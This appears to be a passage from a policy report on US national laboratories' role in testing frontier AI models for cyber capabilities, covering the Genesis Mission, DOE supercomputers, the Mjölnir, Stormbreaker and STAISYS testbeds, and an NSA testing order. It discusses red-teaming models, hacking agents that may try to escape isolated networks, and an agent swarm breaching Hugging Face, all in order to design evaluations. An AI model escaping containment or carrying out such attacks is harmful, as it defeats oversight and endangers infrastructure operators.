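Cleared staff would be as useful in cyber tests as in nuclear ones, though they would do different work. In the nuclear tests, experts had to judge the model's answers, which takes a lot of time. A cyber range can score much of a test automatically, so the laboratory would need cleared people mainly to design a realistic target from secret information and to interpret the results.

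The laboratories' isolated networks would also be valuable for testing hacking agents, but they would have to contain software that may try to escape. In the nuclear red-teaming of chatbots, isolation mostly has to keep the answers from leaking, so those tests are no evidence that it would hold against a hacking agent.

Custody of weights is probably the most useful part of the precedent. OpenAI let a weapons laboratory run o3, one of its leading models, out of the company's reach, and the laboratory managed to do so. But o3 was a commercial product by then. An unreleased model with its safeguards removed would be more dangerous to lose, and its developer might insist on keeping custody of it.

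The method behind the nuclear classifier is harder to transfer to cybersecurity. Few people have a good reason to ask for help with weapons design, so a list of warning signs can separate most dangerous conversations from ordinary ones. But security professionals ask for help with attacks every day. Almost any filter would flag the instructions that Pacific Northwest's researchers gave Claude for the water plant, although their purpose was defence. A cyber version might work for a narrower task, such as detecting signs that a user is targeting a particular kind of relay in the power grid. The laboratories could list these signs without revealing the flaw that makes the relay vulnerable.

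Secrecy is also a bigger problem in cyber testing. If a model can provide too much information about warheads, NNSA can tell the developer privately, because the developer is the main party that has to act. But if a model finds a way into a type of controller, every utility that uses the controller may need to make changes, and a laboratory would have to get the fix to them without publishing the attack. Idaho's CyTRICS programme already works with infrastructure companies, so it would be a sensible place to start.

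## The Genesis Mission and the laboratories' supercomputers

FASST never had an executive order or a law of its own, but its successor, the Genesis Mission, began with an executive order. President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), on November 24, 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. It made the Energy Secretary responsible for the work at DOE and gave the president's science adviser general leadership, including coordination with other agencies.

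### What carried over from FASST

The order does not mention FASST but includes most of the same plans. Under Genesis, DOE would use the government's scientific data to train foundation models for particular sciences, run them on the laboratories' supercomputers and apply them to a list of national problems. Like FASST, Genesis would rely on agreements with technology companies.

The biggest change was in scope. FASST was a DOE initiative, while the order invited other agencies to contribute data and money and to use what DOE built. The order also gave a larger role to AI agents, which would propose hypotheses, plan experiments and in some cases direct robotic laboratories. The administration later added a target, not in the order, of doubling the country's scientific productivity within a decade.

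FASST's few references to safety, including the request for advice on red-teaming, have no counterpart in the Genesis order.

### The platform and its deadlines

The Mission centers on the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that DOE had to set up and run. It would combine supercomputers and secure cloud services with AI agents, simulation programs, scientific models, datasets and equipment for automated experiments. A chemist could, for example, have an agent search a laboratory's data for promising materials, simulate the best ones on a supercomputer and send the results to a robotic laboratory.

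The order set deadlines for building it. By February 22, 2026, 90 days after the signing, the Energy Secretary had to identify the computing, storage and networks that the Mission could use, including those of partner companies. By day 120 (March 24), DOE needed a first set of data and models and a plan for safely adding data from universities, companies and other agencies. By day 240 (July 22), the department had to review which laboratories had robots and production equipment that AI could direct. By the last deadline, day 270 (August 21), the Secretary had to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" on at least one national problem. The words "seek to" made this requirement fairly soft, and it also depended on available funding.

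DOE showed the platform a month early, at a summit in Washington on July 22. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the audience saw a pre-recorded video after several delays, and that some were slightly disappointed it was not live. The video presented a Model Access Gateway, which lets researchers choose a frontier model, create an access key and start work without waiting for a purchase to go through. Users from different institutions can reach the platform with a single sign-on, which Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one.

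It is unclear whether the video met the August deadline. The video shows that DOE had built something, and the winners of Genesis grants were due to get access to it, but a recording is weak evidence that outside researchers could already use the platform on a real problem. On September 18, four weeks after the deadline, DOE's web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025) described the platform as something DOE was still building. DOE does not appear to have announced that the platform had reached an initial operating capability.

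### No duty to test for dangerous capabilities

The order does not require anyone to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, helping someone make a weapon or evading their developer's control, and it does not require companies to submit their models. It uses the word "test" only for AI agents that test scientific hypotheses. Its "Evaluation and Reporting" section requires the Secretary to send the president a yearly report on the Mission itself, covering matters such as the platform's status, its users and the scientific results.

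The order's security rules are meant to protect the platform and its data. DOE must vet users, set cybersecurity standards for outside partners and enforce the rules on classified information and exports. These rules could also help a laboratory protect a company's model weights. The order calls for standard "model-sharing agreements" with partners, which DOE could use to obtain a model for testing. The order therefore leaves room for tests, but a laboratory would have to justify them under some other programme.

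LawAI, a legal research institute, saw the order as an opportunity to modernize the oversight of dual-use research, which can serve harmful as well as useful ends. It was concerned with fields such as biotechnology, where AI and automated laboratories may speed up both harmful and useful work. That oversight would cover research done with the platform, but the government would not learn much from it about whether a company's general model can break into a network.

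The Genesis Mission's closest equivalent to a cyber test is DOE's work on its own defences. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the Mission, said in February 2026 that the teams building the platform had a red team and a blue team from the first day. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he said they would use the most powerful AI both to attack and to defend their own systems. The teams must learn something about the models from this, but their aim is to test the platform. A model that fails against a well-defended government system might still get into an average company's, so testers would also have to run it against other targets to measure its abilities.

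### Partners and money

On December 18, 2025, DOE announced agreements with 24 organizations (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The organizations included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the chip makers AMD and Cerebras. All had either answered a DOE request for information or already had projects with the laboratories. The agreements were memorandums of understanding (insideHPC, *Genesis Mission*, 2025), which usually record an intention to work together without committing either side to much.

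In February 2026, DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to organize this cooperation. One of its working groups covers "AI model development and validation", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium*. As under FASST, validation here probably means checking a model's scientific predictions. The consortium had about 40 members in July and about 70 in November.

On October 8, eleven of the companies made larger pledges, totaling $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The pledges are mostly in kind, so their value depends on how the companies price their own products. The total probably includes some of the $800 million in partner commitments that DOE announced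 in July, because in late November Gil put all industry commitments at only $2.5 billion.

The pledges bring frontier models into the laboratories much faster than a purchasing process would. They also make it harder for a DOE testing programme to be independent, because three of the companies whose models most need testing have promised DOE's main AI programme half a billion dollars' worth of help.

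Public money came more slowly, but unlike FASST, Genesis had some from the start. In December 2025, DOE announced over $320 million to begin building the platform, drawing on the July 2025 tax and spending law and other appropriations (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). Most of it went to the national laboratories, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). In July 2026, more than 15 federal agencies joined the Mission and committed over $5 billion.

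Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In November, the Senate's spending committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Without an agreed budget, a stopgap law due to expire on December 11 held DOE at its 2026 funding levels. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for Genesis.

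Gil has said that the Mission needs a law as well as money to last, and in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) he called for a bipartisan act. His concern is reasonable, because a later president could cancel the order as easily as Trump dropped FASST.

### The projects

By February 2026, DOE had chosen 26 science and technology challenges for the Mission, and in March it invited research teams to apply for $293 million in funding. Gil told Axios that the call drew more than 5,000 proposals, two and a half times as many as the next largest in the department's history.

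DOE announced 278 winners on July 22, roughly one in eighteen proposals. Universities led 168 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Sixteen laboratories took part in at least one project. The largest award was $60 million over three years for using AI to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply. Most of the others were first-phase awards to small teams, and DOE could still withdraw a selection while negotiating the terms.

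On October 8, DOE added 12 larger, second-phase projects worth $159 million and six small ones, bringing the total to 297. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes all 12. They include a digital copy of a fusion device, a tool for designing chips that survive radiation, and AI systems that help operate particle accelerators. Argonne National Laboratory will use AI to write and check scientific software for supercomputers. None of the 12 is about hacking or testing commercial models.

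The Mission's wider list of challenges includes national security. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*, the Defense Department and NNSA will use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapons components, so here too the tests are of the components rather than the AI.

### "Super intelligence" in DOE's documents

The October announcement promised to advance "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", although the projects use the same kinds of AI as those in July. The wording changed because of the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on September 29. It required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" on their websites and in reports, letters and other documents that are not laws.

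The order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Agencies did not have to change earlier regulations, contracts or grants. As a result, DOE's older documents refer to AI and its newer ones to SI, sometimes for the same project. On its main Genesis page, the department promised an "AI-for-science ecosystem" in mid-September and an "SI-for-science ecosystem" after the order.

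Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, and Hawley and Blumenthal used "artificial superintelligence" in roughly that sense in their bill. In DOE pages about testing, however, "SI" means ordinary AI systems.

### The supercomputers

Backers of almost every plan cited the laboratories' computers as a resource. The three fastest, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, can each do more than a billion billion calculations a second. Most of that power comes from accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. Nearly all large AI models run on such chips.

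The supercomputers are either open or classified. Researchers from universities, companies and other laboratories can apply to use the open ones. The classified ones are on isolated networks at the weapons laboratories, and only people with clearances can use them.

| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | About 37,600 AMD MI250X | Open | Open to researchers since 2023 |
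| Aurora | Argonne | About 63,700 Intel Max | Open | Open to researchers since January 2025 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | About 44,500 AMD MI300A | Classified | In service since 2025 |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper | Classified since 2025 | Unveiled in 2024 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | Open | Announced in October 2025 for early 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Open | Announced in October 2025 for the first half of 2026 |
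| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Open | Announced in October 2025 |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Open | Announced in May 2025 for late 2026 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Classified | Announced in October 2025 for 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Open | Announced in October 2025 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Open | Announced in October 2025 for delivery in 2028 |

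The dates for machines announced since 2025 are DOE's original plans, which often slip. Aurora was first due in 2018 but opened to researchers in 2025.

Several of the new machines are part of the Genesis Mission. Lux and Discovery will support the American Science Cloud, a shared computing service for researchers (Jamison 2026, *The Genesis Mission*). NNSA is responsible for the Mission's classified AI work. Most of the new capacity is therefore on open machines, where a laboratory would be least willing to put an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

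### Training a model and running one

Training a model places different demands on a computer than running it does. In training, thousands of accelerator chips work on one job for weeks or months. They have to combine their results after each small step before any of them can continue, so the links between them must be extremely fast, and one broken chip can hold up the rest. Supercomputers suit this work because they were designed for large physics simulations, which have a similar structure.

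Running a finished model, which engineers call inference or serving, is easier to divide up. The computer loads a copy of the weights into the memory of a group of accelerators, which then answers prompts. A second group with its own copy can answer other prompts without communicating with the first. Testers who want twice as many agents can usually start more copies.

The first limit is memory. One copy of a model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill about 1,000 gigabytes. Each accelerator on Frontier has 128 gigabytes of memory, so running the model would take at least eight of them. In practice it would take more, because the computer also has to store a working record of everything each agent has read and written during its attempt. That record may be very long for a hacking agent that has been running for 15 hours.

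Beyond that minimum, the number of agents running at once matters. While one agent waits, for example for a program to scan the network, the same accelerators can serve others, so it is cheaper to run a group of agents together than one at a time.

AISI's costs on its Zero Energy range give a rough estimate of how many chips a test would need. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour. If an accelerator costs $3 an hour to rent, that would pay for fewer than four. Twelve simultaneous runs would need about 44, or roughly 0.1 percent of Frontier's accelerators. The real number could be a few times higher or lower, because prices include more than the cost of chips and Frontier's chips are several generations old. Even so, a test of this size would need only a small cluster with enough memory, not a supercomputer.

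Testing a swarm of agents would take much more computing power than testing one. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a government might reasonably want to know what a thousand copies of a model could do together. By the same estimate, a thousand agents would need about 3,600 accelerators, almost a tenth of Frontier's total. Few organizations other than the AI companies and the big cloud providers have that many available, and fewer still could keep the results secret. This is probably the best argument for using the laboratories' largest machines in cyber testing, though nobody in the Genesis Mission has made it publicly.

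A company's model may also not run well on the laboratory's chips. Developers adapt their software to the accelerators they use, and moving it to another maker's can take weeks. OpenAI's model was probably easier to run on Venado's Nvidia chips than it would have been on Aurora's Intel chips. A laboratory that wanted to test models from several companies would do best with a common type of chip, which is an advantage of the newer machines.

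### Who gets time on the machines

Scientists normally compete for time on DOE's open supercomputers. Once a year, the largest programme, INCITE, awards about 60 percent of the time on Frontier and Aurora. Teams apply in the spring, reviewers judge the scientific merit of the proposals, and the winners start the following January. DOE awards another share to projects that fit its own missions, and the laboratories' directors keep a reserve for urgent or exploratory work. Time is free for researchers who publish their results, but companies that want to keep their results private have to pay.

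A test of an unreleased model fits this system badly. The testers might have only a few weeks' notice, their results would be secret, and their work would be of no scientific interest to the reviewers. Only the director's reserve could be allocated quickly enough, and other urgent requests also draw on it. The 297 Genesis projects will increase the competition.

The three weapons laboratories compete for time on El Capitan and Venado, and their first duty is the nuclear stockpile. Before a cyber test could run on either machine, NNSA would have to decide that the test mattered more than some of the stockpile work, at least for a few days.

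A team that has won time on a machine submits jobs to a queue, and a scheduling program starts each job when enough accelerators are free. Most jobs have a time limit, typically a day or less, so that one user cannot block the others. But half of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy took longer than about 42 hours. A scientist whose simulation reaches the limit can save it and continue later, but an agent that stops in the middle of an attack may lose its connections to the target. Testers would therefore need a reserved part of the machine, which DOE can arrange but which sits idle whenever the agents are waiting.

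Researchers who use the Model Access Gateway avoid the queue. A researcher at Idaho or Pacific Northwest could, in principle, use an access key to connect a frontier model to a control-system platform, much as Pacific Northwest's team used Claude on the model water plant. This could save months in defensive research, but testing a model's capabilities this way would probably have the same drawbacks as testing any public model that runs on its company's servers.

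### What computing power cannot supply

A realistic cyberattack test needs a company network with Windows machines, user accounts, security software and many mistakes for an attacker to find. A supercomputer does not provide this, because most of it runs the same version of Linux and a limited set of scientific software. Administrators are unlikely to allow such a network on a machine that hundreds of scientists share.

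The target would therefore run on separate servers, which can be small, as they are for Sandia's emulated power systems. The supercomputer would run the model, and the scaffold would run alongside the target and carry out the model's commands there. Only text would need to pass between the supercomputer and the servers, which makes the connection fairly easy to monitor. But staff would have to build the connection, decide what may cross it and watch it during the test. DOE would have to pay them separately, because an award of machine time does not include staff.

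More computing power improves a test once the rest of it is in place. Testers can make a hundred attempts instead of ten, give each one a larger token budget and compare several versions of a model. A model that succeeds half the time could easily appear to succeed only 30 percent of the time in ten attempts, which would be very unlikely in a hundred. But extra attempts cannot correct a fault in the target. If a router gives every agent access that it should have had to earn, as happened on Zero Energy, testers will get a more precise success rate but still won't know whether the agents could have gained that access themselves.

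## The AI testbeds the laboratories opened in 2026

A DOE programme much smaller than the Genesis Mission, which was building a platform for science, produced AI testbeds for the energy sector. Lawrence Livermore opened Mjölnir in April 2026 and Stormbreaker in July, and Sandia announced funding for the STAISYS project in August. Mjölnir tests how well a model withstands attacks, and STAISYS will do much the same for AI inside an emulated energy system. Only Stormbreaker is offered as a way to measure how well a model can attack, and DOE presents it mainly as a tool for organizations that want to use AI, not as a check on frontier models before release.

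### The programme behind the testbeds

CESER, the DOE office that protects energy infrastructure, pays for this work through AI-FORTS (Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems). The programme began in 2024, according to ExecutiveGov, and unlike FASST it survived the change of administration. CESER's existing legal duty to protect the energy sector and its annual appropriation probably helped, because they meant AI-FORTS did not depend on an executive order.

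DOE's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists three priorities for the programme. "Secure From AI" covers defence against attackers who use AI, including methods for evaluating such attacks in advance. "Secure With AI" covers AI tools for defenders, such as software that spots unusual activity on a control network. "Secure AI" covers protection of the AI systems that energy companies use. A hands-on cyber test of a frontier model would belong under "Secure From AI", but most projects CESER has announced fit the other two priorities better.

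C2E2, a Sandia project that CESER has funded since 2024, is one tool for defenders. It uses language models to help grid operators work out when and where an attack is happening, according to DOE (2026). Sandia Lab News (2026) reports that earlier work concentrated on detecting attacks because locating them is harder. DOE says the tool cut the time to prepare grid data from about two months to a few hours, and that it detects and locates threats with 95 percent accuracy. As with the nuclear classifier, its usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms.

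### Mjölnir: attacking the model

CESER and Livermore launched Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management, on April 14, 2026. Argonne, for example, has helped develop a model that calculates the possible states of a power grid. An Argonne department manager told a conference in November that the model had run 4,000 times faster than most utilities' current methods, according to MeriTalk (2026). Before relying on such a model, a utility would need to know whether someone could trick it.

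A test on Mjölnir begins when a user uploads a model, according to DOE's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The user may be a utility, a grid operator, a technology vendor, an AI company, a national laboratory or another "qualified" organization.

The user then runs various adversarial tests. DOE says an attacker might want to manipulate the model's behaviour or extract private information from it. Suppose a utility uses a model to forecast the next day's electricity demand. An attacker might slightly alter the temperature readings to make the forecast too low, which would lead the utility to schedule too little power. Another attacker might question a model repeatedly to recover customer records from its training data.

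Mjölnir then reports how likely the model is to behave incorrectly, behave unsafely or expose sensitive data. It also reports how the model performs when something around it has failed or an attacker has broken in.

Finally, the user can compare models. DOE promises that the platform will show which model is most robust "and by what margin", which would help a utility choose between two products if both went through the same tests. But the margin can depend on the strength of the attack. One forecasting model might cope better than another with small changes to its data but worse with large ones, so a utility relying on a single score could choose the wrong product. A model with a good score might also be vulnerable to new kinds of attack that the test didn't include.

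DOE did not list the model types Mjölnir supports or the attacks it includes, and appears not to have published any scores. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* adds no technical detail.

It is therefore unclear whether anyone could test a closed frontier model there. A utility cannot upload a model like Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because only the developer has the weights. AI companies are also permitted users, so the developer could upload it, but it would first want to know who else could access the copy. Mjölnir could also send its tests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers, but DOE mentions only uploading. Many AI products are built on closed models, and utilities that buy them have the same reasons to test them.

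Mjölnir is closest to the "red-teaming platform" meaning of "testbed" among the three, so its scores don't indicate how well a model can hack.

### Stormbreaker: giving the model a task

Three months later, CESER and Livermore extended Mjölnir with Stormbreaker, which is used to test large language models and AI agents in power systems and other operational technology. DOE's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) says operators can use Stormbreaker to learn how well AI supports defensive tasks and how it could serve "in offensive or adversarial contexts". DOE presented none of its other 2026 testbeds as clearly as a way to measure a model's ability to attack.

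DOE started from the view that the result of a test depends on the model, the instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the target environment. An ordinary benchmark gives different models the same fixed set of problems, so it varies only the model. DOE wrote that such benchmarks are useful for comparisons but may not show how an AI system will perform once an organization starts using it.

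Stormbreaker has two methods for dealing with this. In "configuration transfer", testers change one or more of these components and measure the effect. For example, they could keep the model and the target the same but give the agent a network scanner in only half of the runs. If it succeeded much more often with the scanner, they would know that the tool mattered. AISI used a similar design to test token budgets and found a large effect.

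In "limit discovery", testers make a scenario harder until the model fails. An agent might start with an operator's password and a direct connection to a substation controller. If it opened a circuit breaker, the testers could take away the password, then add a firewall, then have someone watch for intruders. Such a test could stay useful longer than a fixed range like AISI's The Last Ones, which the best models now finish, but only if the testers can keep inventing harder versions.

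The right configuration depends on the purpose of the test. A utility choosing an assistant for its security staff should test the model with the tools and instructions it plans to install. A government assessing how dangerous a model is needs to test the strongest set-up an attacker could put together, which takes more skill and money to find. Stormbreaker could probably do either kind of test, though DOE describes only the needs of organizations that want to deploy AI safely.

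DOE also did not explain what the target environments consist of. If they are emulated, Stormbreaker includes a small cyber range and can host a hands-on cyber test, but if they are only simulated, the test is closer to a planning exercise. Outsiders cannot tell which, because DOE named no models and gave no scores. It invited organizations to get in touch for a demonstration, so they may not yet be able to log in and use Stormbreaker themselves.

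Stormbreaker is meant to fill a real gap. *CritBench*, a paper by Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, argues that existing tests of language models' hacking ability focus overwhelmingly on ordinary computer networks and miss the special protocols and constraints of industrial equipment. The three researchers built their own test framework for digital substations that use IEC 61850, an international standard for communication between substation devices. Since a university team can also build this kind of test, DOE's advantage would have to come from more realistic targets or access to better models.

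### STAISYS: AI inside an emulated energy system

STAISYS (Scaled Testing for AI Systems) is one of four AI-FORTS projects that Sandia National Laboratories leads. Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes the other three as tools for defenders. CyPhyAI will choose and carry out responses to an attack, CALYPSO will explain to operators what caused an alarm, and GANDALF will build on C2E2 to find unusual patterns in grid data.

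The STAISYS team will put AI systems into emulated energy systems, simulate attacks on them and record what happens. Testers could then find out whether an attack that fools an AI tool also causes a blackout. Mjölnir's measures, as DOE describes them, focus on the model itself. Sandia has not said whether STAISYS will use the lab's existing emulator, SCEPTRE.

Sandia plans to run experiments "at scale" and use statistics to estimate the damage from different kinds of attack, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The number of runs matters most for rare events. If an attack fails in all of 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. About 300 failures in a row would lower that limit to 1 percent. Few utilities would accept a 10 percent chance that an attacker could turn off the power, so 30 attempts would not be enough to reassure them.

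The project will also develop "AI kill chains". In security, a kill chain is the sequence of stages in an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage. Sandia does not define "AI kill chain", which could mean the stages of an attack on an AI system or of an attack that uses AI. The first seems more likely, because the project's stated goal is to evaluate how AI in energy infrastructure performs against cyber threats.

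Sandia has not published the size of the STAISYS award, a completion date or any results. CESER's entire budget for Sandia in fiscal year 2026 was about $16.6 million, so the project probably received a few million dollars at most. In November 2026, ExecutiveGov still described it as a project that CESER and Sandia were advancing.

Judging by its design, STAISYS is a cyber range in which the AI is part of the target. Other laboratories have used their ranges in the same way. In another CESER-sponsored project, red teams at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) use the laboratory's ARIES Cyber Range to attack AI models meant to protect groups of small power sources, such as solar panels and batteries. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) works with industry on AMARANTH, a project on the safety and resilience of AI in the grid, which a different DOE office funds.

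### Why the sector's own AI came first

CESER's job under the law is to protect the energy sector, which is already adopting AI. Sage Briscoe, who heads AI-FORTS, told an interviewer that organizations need to find out whether new software could give attackers another way into their networks. That concern applies to any software, but utilities have less experience evaluating AI than other software, and the Trump administration is encouraging them to use more AI.

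Many energy companies would struggle to do their own testing. Private companies own or operate about 80 percent of the energy sector (Jamison, 2026, *DOE CESER Unveils First Strategy Plan to Strengthen Energy Sector Security*). Alex Fitzsimmons, then the director of CESER, said that some of them have one person for all their computer systems and still have to defend themselves against foreign governments. A shared platform that compares products is a good way to help such companies.

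CESER has similar reasons for emphasising tools for defenders. Fitzsimmons told CyberScoop that AI-FORTS was prioritising AI for cyber defence because attackers were investing in AI too. His successor, Andrew McClure, said in September that AI was among the top three priorities across the office's 32 programmes and that everything CESER did would be "with an eye toward commercialization", according to MeriTalk's *DOE Cyber Chief Warns Industry*. A tool that utilities can buy fits that commercial aim better than a test whose results the government might have to keep secret.

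These are good reasons to build Mjölnir, but weaker reasons to put off testing models as attackers. A utility can refuse to install a vulnerable AI product, but it cannot stop a criminal from using a frontier model to attack it. The one-person company that Fitzsimmons described would be among the easiest victims. Knowing which kinds of control system the best models can already break into would help CESER decide where to send its limited help.

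In November, McClure said that DOE wanted to rebalance "the imperative from defense to offense". His example was Project Armor, a five-year effort to strengthen critical energy sites against attack, rather than a plan to study AI attacks.

### Letting the model attack

Mjölnir sends attacks to the model and records its responses. To test the model as the attacker instead, Livermore would have to give it a target network, a scaffold to run its commands and a goal that testers could check. Stormbreaker appears to supply at least part of this, so extending it would make more sense than rebuilding Mjölnir.

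Even then, Livermore would need to separate the work from the shared platform. Utilities and vendors are meant to bring their own models to Mjölnir, and some may contain private data. An agent trying to break into systems should not run alongside those models. Livermore would also need versions of the frontier models without safeguards.

STAISYS already emulates energy systems that would be suitable targets, but its attacks are simulated, so Sandia would have to replace them with a model that chooses its own actions. Testers would then measure how far the model got as well as how much damage it did. The AI system that Sandia had planned to test could stay as a defender, which would make the target harder to attack and more like a future power company. The statistical methods would need little change.

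The laboratories have already closed part of this gap. In 2025, Claude rebuilt and ran an attack on a model water plant at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which described the partnership as a way for Anthropic to get its technology rigorously tested to prevent misuse. The project had a real target and a leading company's AI model but lacked the repeatable methods of CESER's testbeds. Neither design prevents CESER from combining the two, but Anthropic or another developer would have to agree.

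### The 2027 budget request

The administration wants AI to play a larger part in CESER's research while the office's overall budget shrinks. DOE's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $160.2 million for the office, down 16 percent from $190 million in 2026. AI-FORTS has no budget line of its own and falls under a $27 million item for technology development, which also covers research on wildfires, severe weather and physical attacks on substations.

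MeriTalk's *DOE Budget Proposal Shifts CESER’s Cyber R&D Toward AI, Cuts Spending* reports that the 2027 request moves the emphasis of research to AI, after the 2026 request had spread it across many kinds of threat. DOE's figures do not fit that description well. Its *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts CESER's AI spending at $33.5 million in 2025 and $25.5 million in 2026, with $17.8 million requested for 2027. The request would cut AI spending by 30 percent in one year, almost twice the percentage cut to the whole office. DOE wrote that AI-FORTS would get only "slightly" less than in 2025. This could be true if CESER's other AI work took most of the cut, but DOE gave no separate figure for the programme.

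The request includes some support for testing AI as an attacker. DOE wants AI-FORTS to "characterize and counter AI-enabled offensive cyber capabilities from threat actors", and says work against hostile uses of AI will "ramp up". It also plans to develop its AI testbeds further and get more companies to use them, but it says their purpose is to assess the security of AI that organizations deploy.

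Livermore's CESER funding for all kinds of work would rise from $22.8 million to $26.1 million, while funding for every other laboratory on DOE's list would fall, with Sandia's dropping to $11.8 million. Mjölnir and Stormbreaker may therefore be easier to sustain than STAISYS. Congress had not approved any of these figures when the stopgap law took effect, but the amounts are large enough for a modest cyber test. CESER's reduced AI request is still larger than CAISI's annual budget.

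## Cyber testing goes to the National Security Agency in 2026

While CESER was opening testbeds for energy companies in spring 2026, the White House was deciding which agency should measure the hacking ability of frontier models before release. The question became urgent in April, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA the central role and did not mention DOE.

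### The contest over who should test

The Commerce Department started with an advantage, because its testing center, CAISI, already had agreements with leading AI companies and had tested some unreleased models. But CAISI was small, and Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said it did not have the staff or computing power of the big technology companies, according to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). An article on the legal website Lawfare argued that the government already had the powers it needed for voluntary tests. The article said companies could send CAISI any model with substantially new abilities, and CISA could then pay for help to defenders.

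Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in early May that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy, was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of the AI that federal, state and local governments use.

Later that month, the NSA became the favorite. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to models with hacking abilities, but he also wanted a role for Commerce. DOE does not seem to have been a serious candidate, although NNSA was still officially in charge of testing models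 for nuclear risk.

The administration also disagreed about how long the government should have. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, because he did not want to risk the US lead over China. The final version allowed up to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the shorter limit a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

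### What the order requires

Most of the order is about defence against hackers who use AI. It set deadlines for protecting government networks and put the Treasury Department in charge of a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws. The testing provisions, in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the lead agencies 60 days, until August 1, to do two things.

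The first was to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not describe the benchmark. It could be a set of questions, a series of small hacking challenges or a full cyber range, and these would measure different things.

The second was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development met the definition. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the first partners receive the model, which may be well before its public release.

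The order does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for new models, and it depends on money that the agencies already have.

| Agency or official | Part in the testing provisions |
|---|---|
| Defense Department, through the NSA | Joint lead; the NSA director sets the threshold |
| Treasury Department | Joint lead |
| Department of Homeland Security, through CISA | Joint lead; CISA's director advises on the threshold |
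| National Cyber Director, on behalf of the White House Chief of Staff | Advises on the whole process, including the threshold |
| The president's science adviser | Advises on the whole process, including the threshold |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Advises on the process, with no stated role in setting the threshold |
| Other agencies | Coordination "as appropriate" |

The order does not mention DOE. It even assigns CISA to help local utilities get better defensive tools, although DOE's CESER leads the government's work on risks to the energy sector. DOE could still take part as one of the "other agencies" if the lead agencies invited it. NSPM-11, which Trump issued three days later, does name DOE, but for helping companies secure advanced AI.

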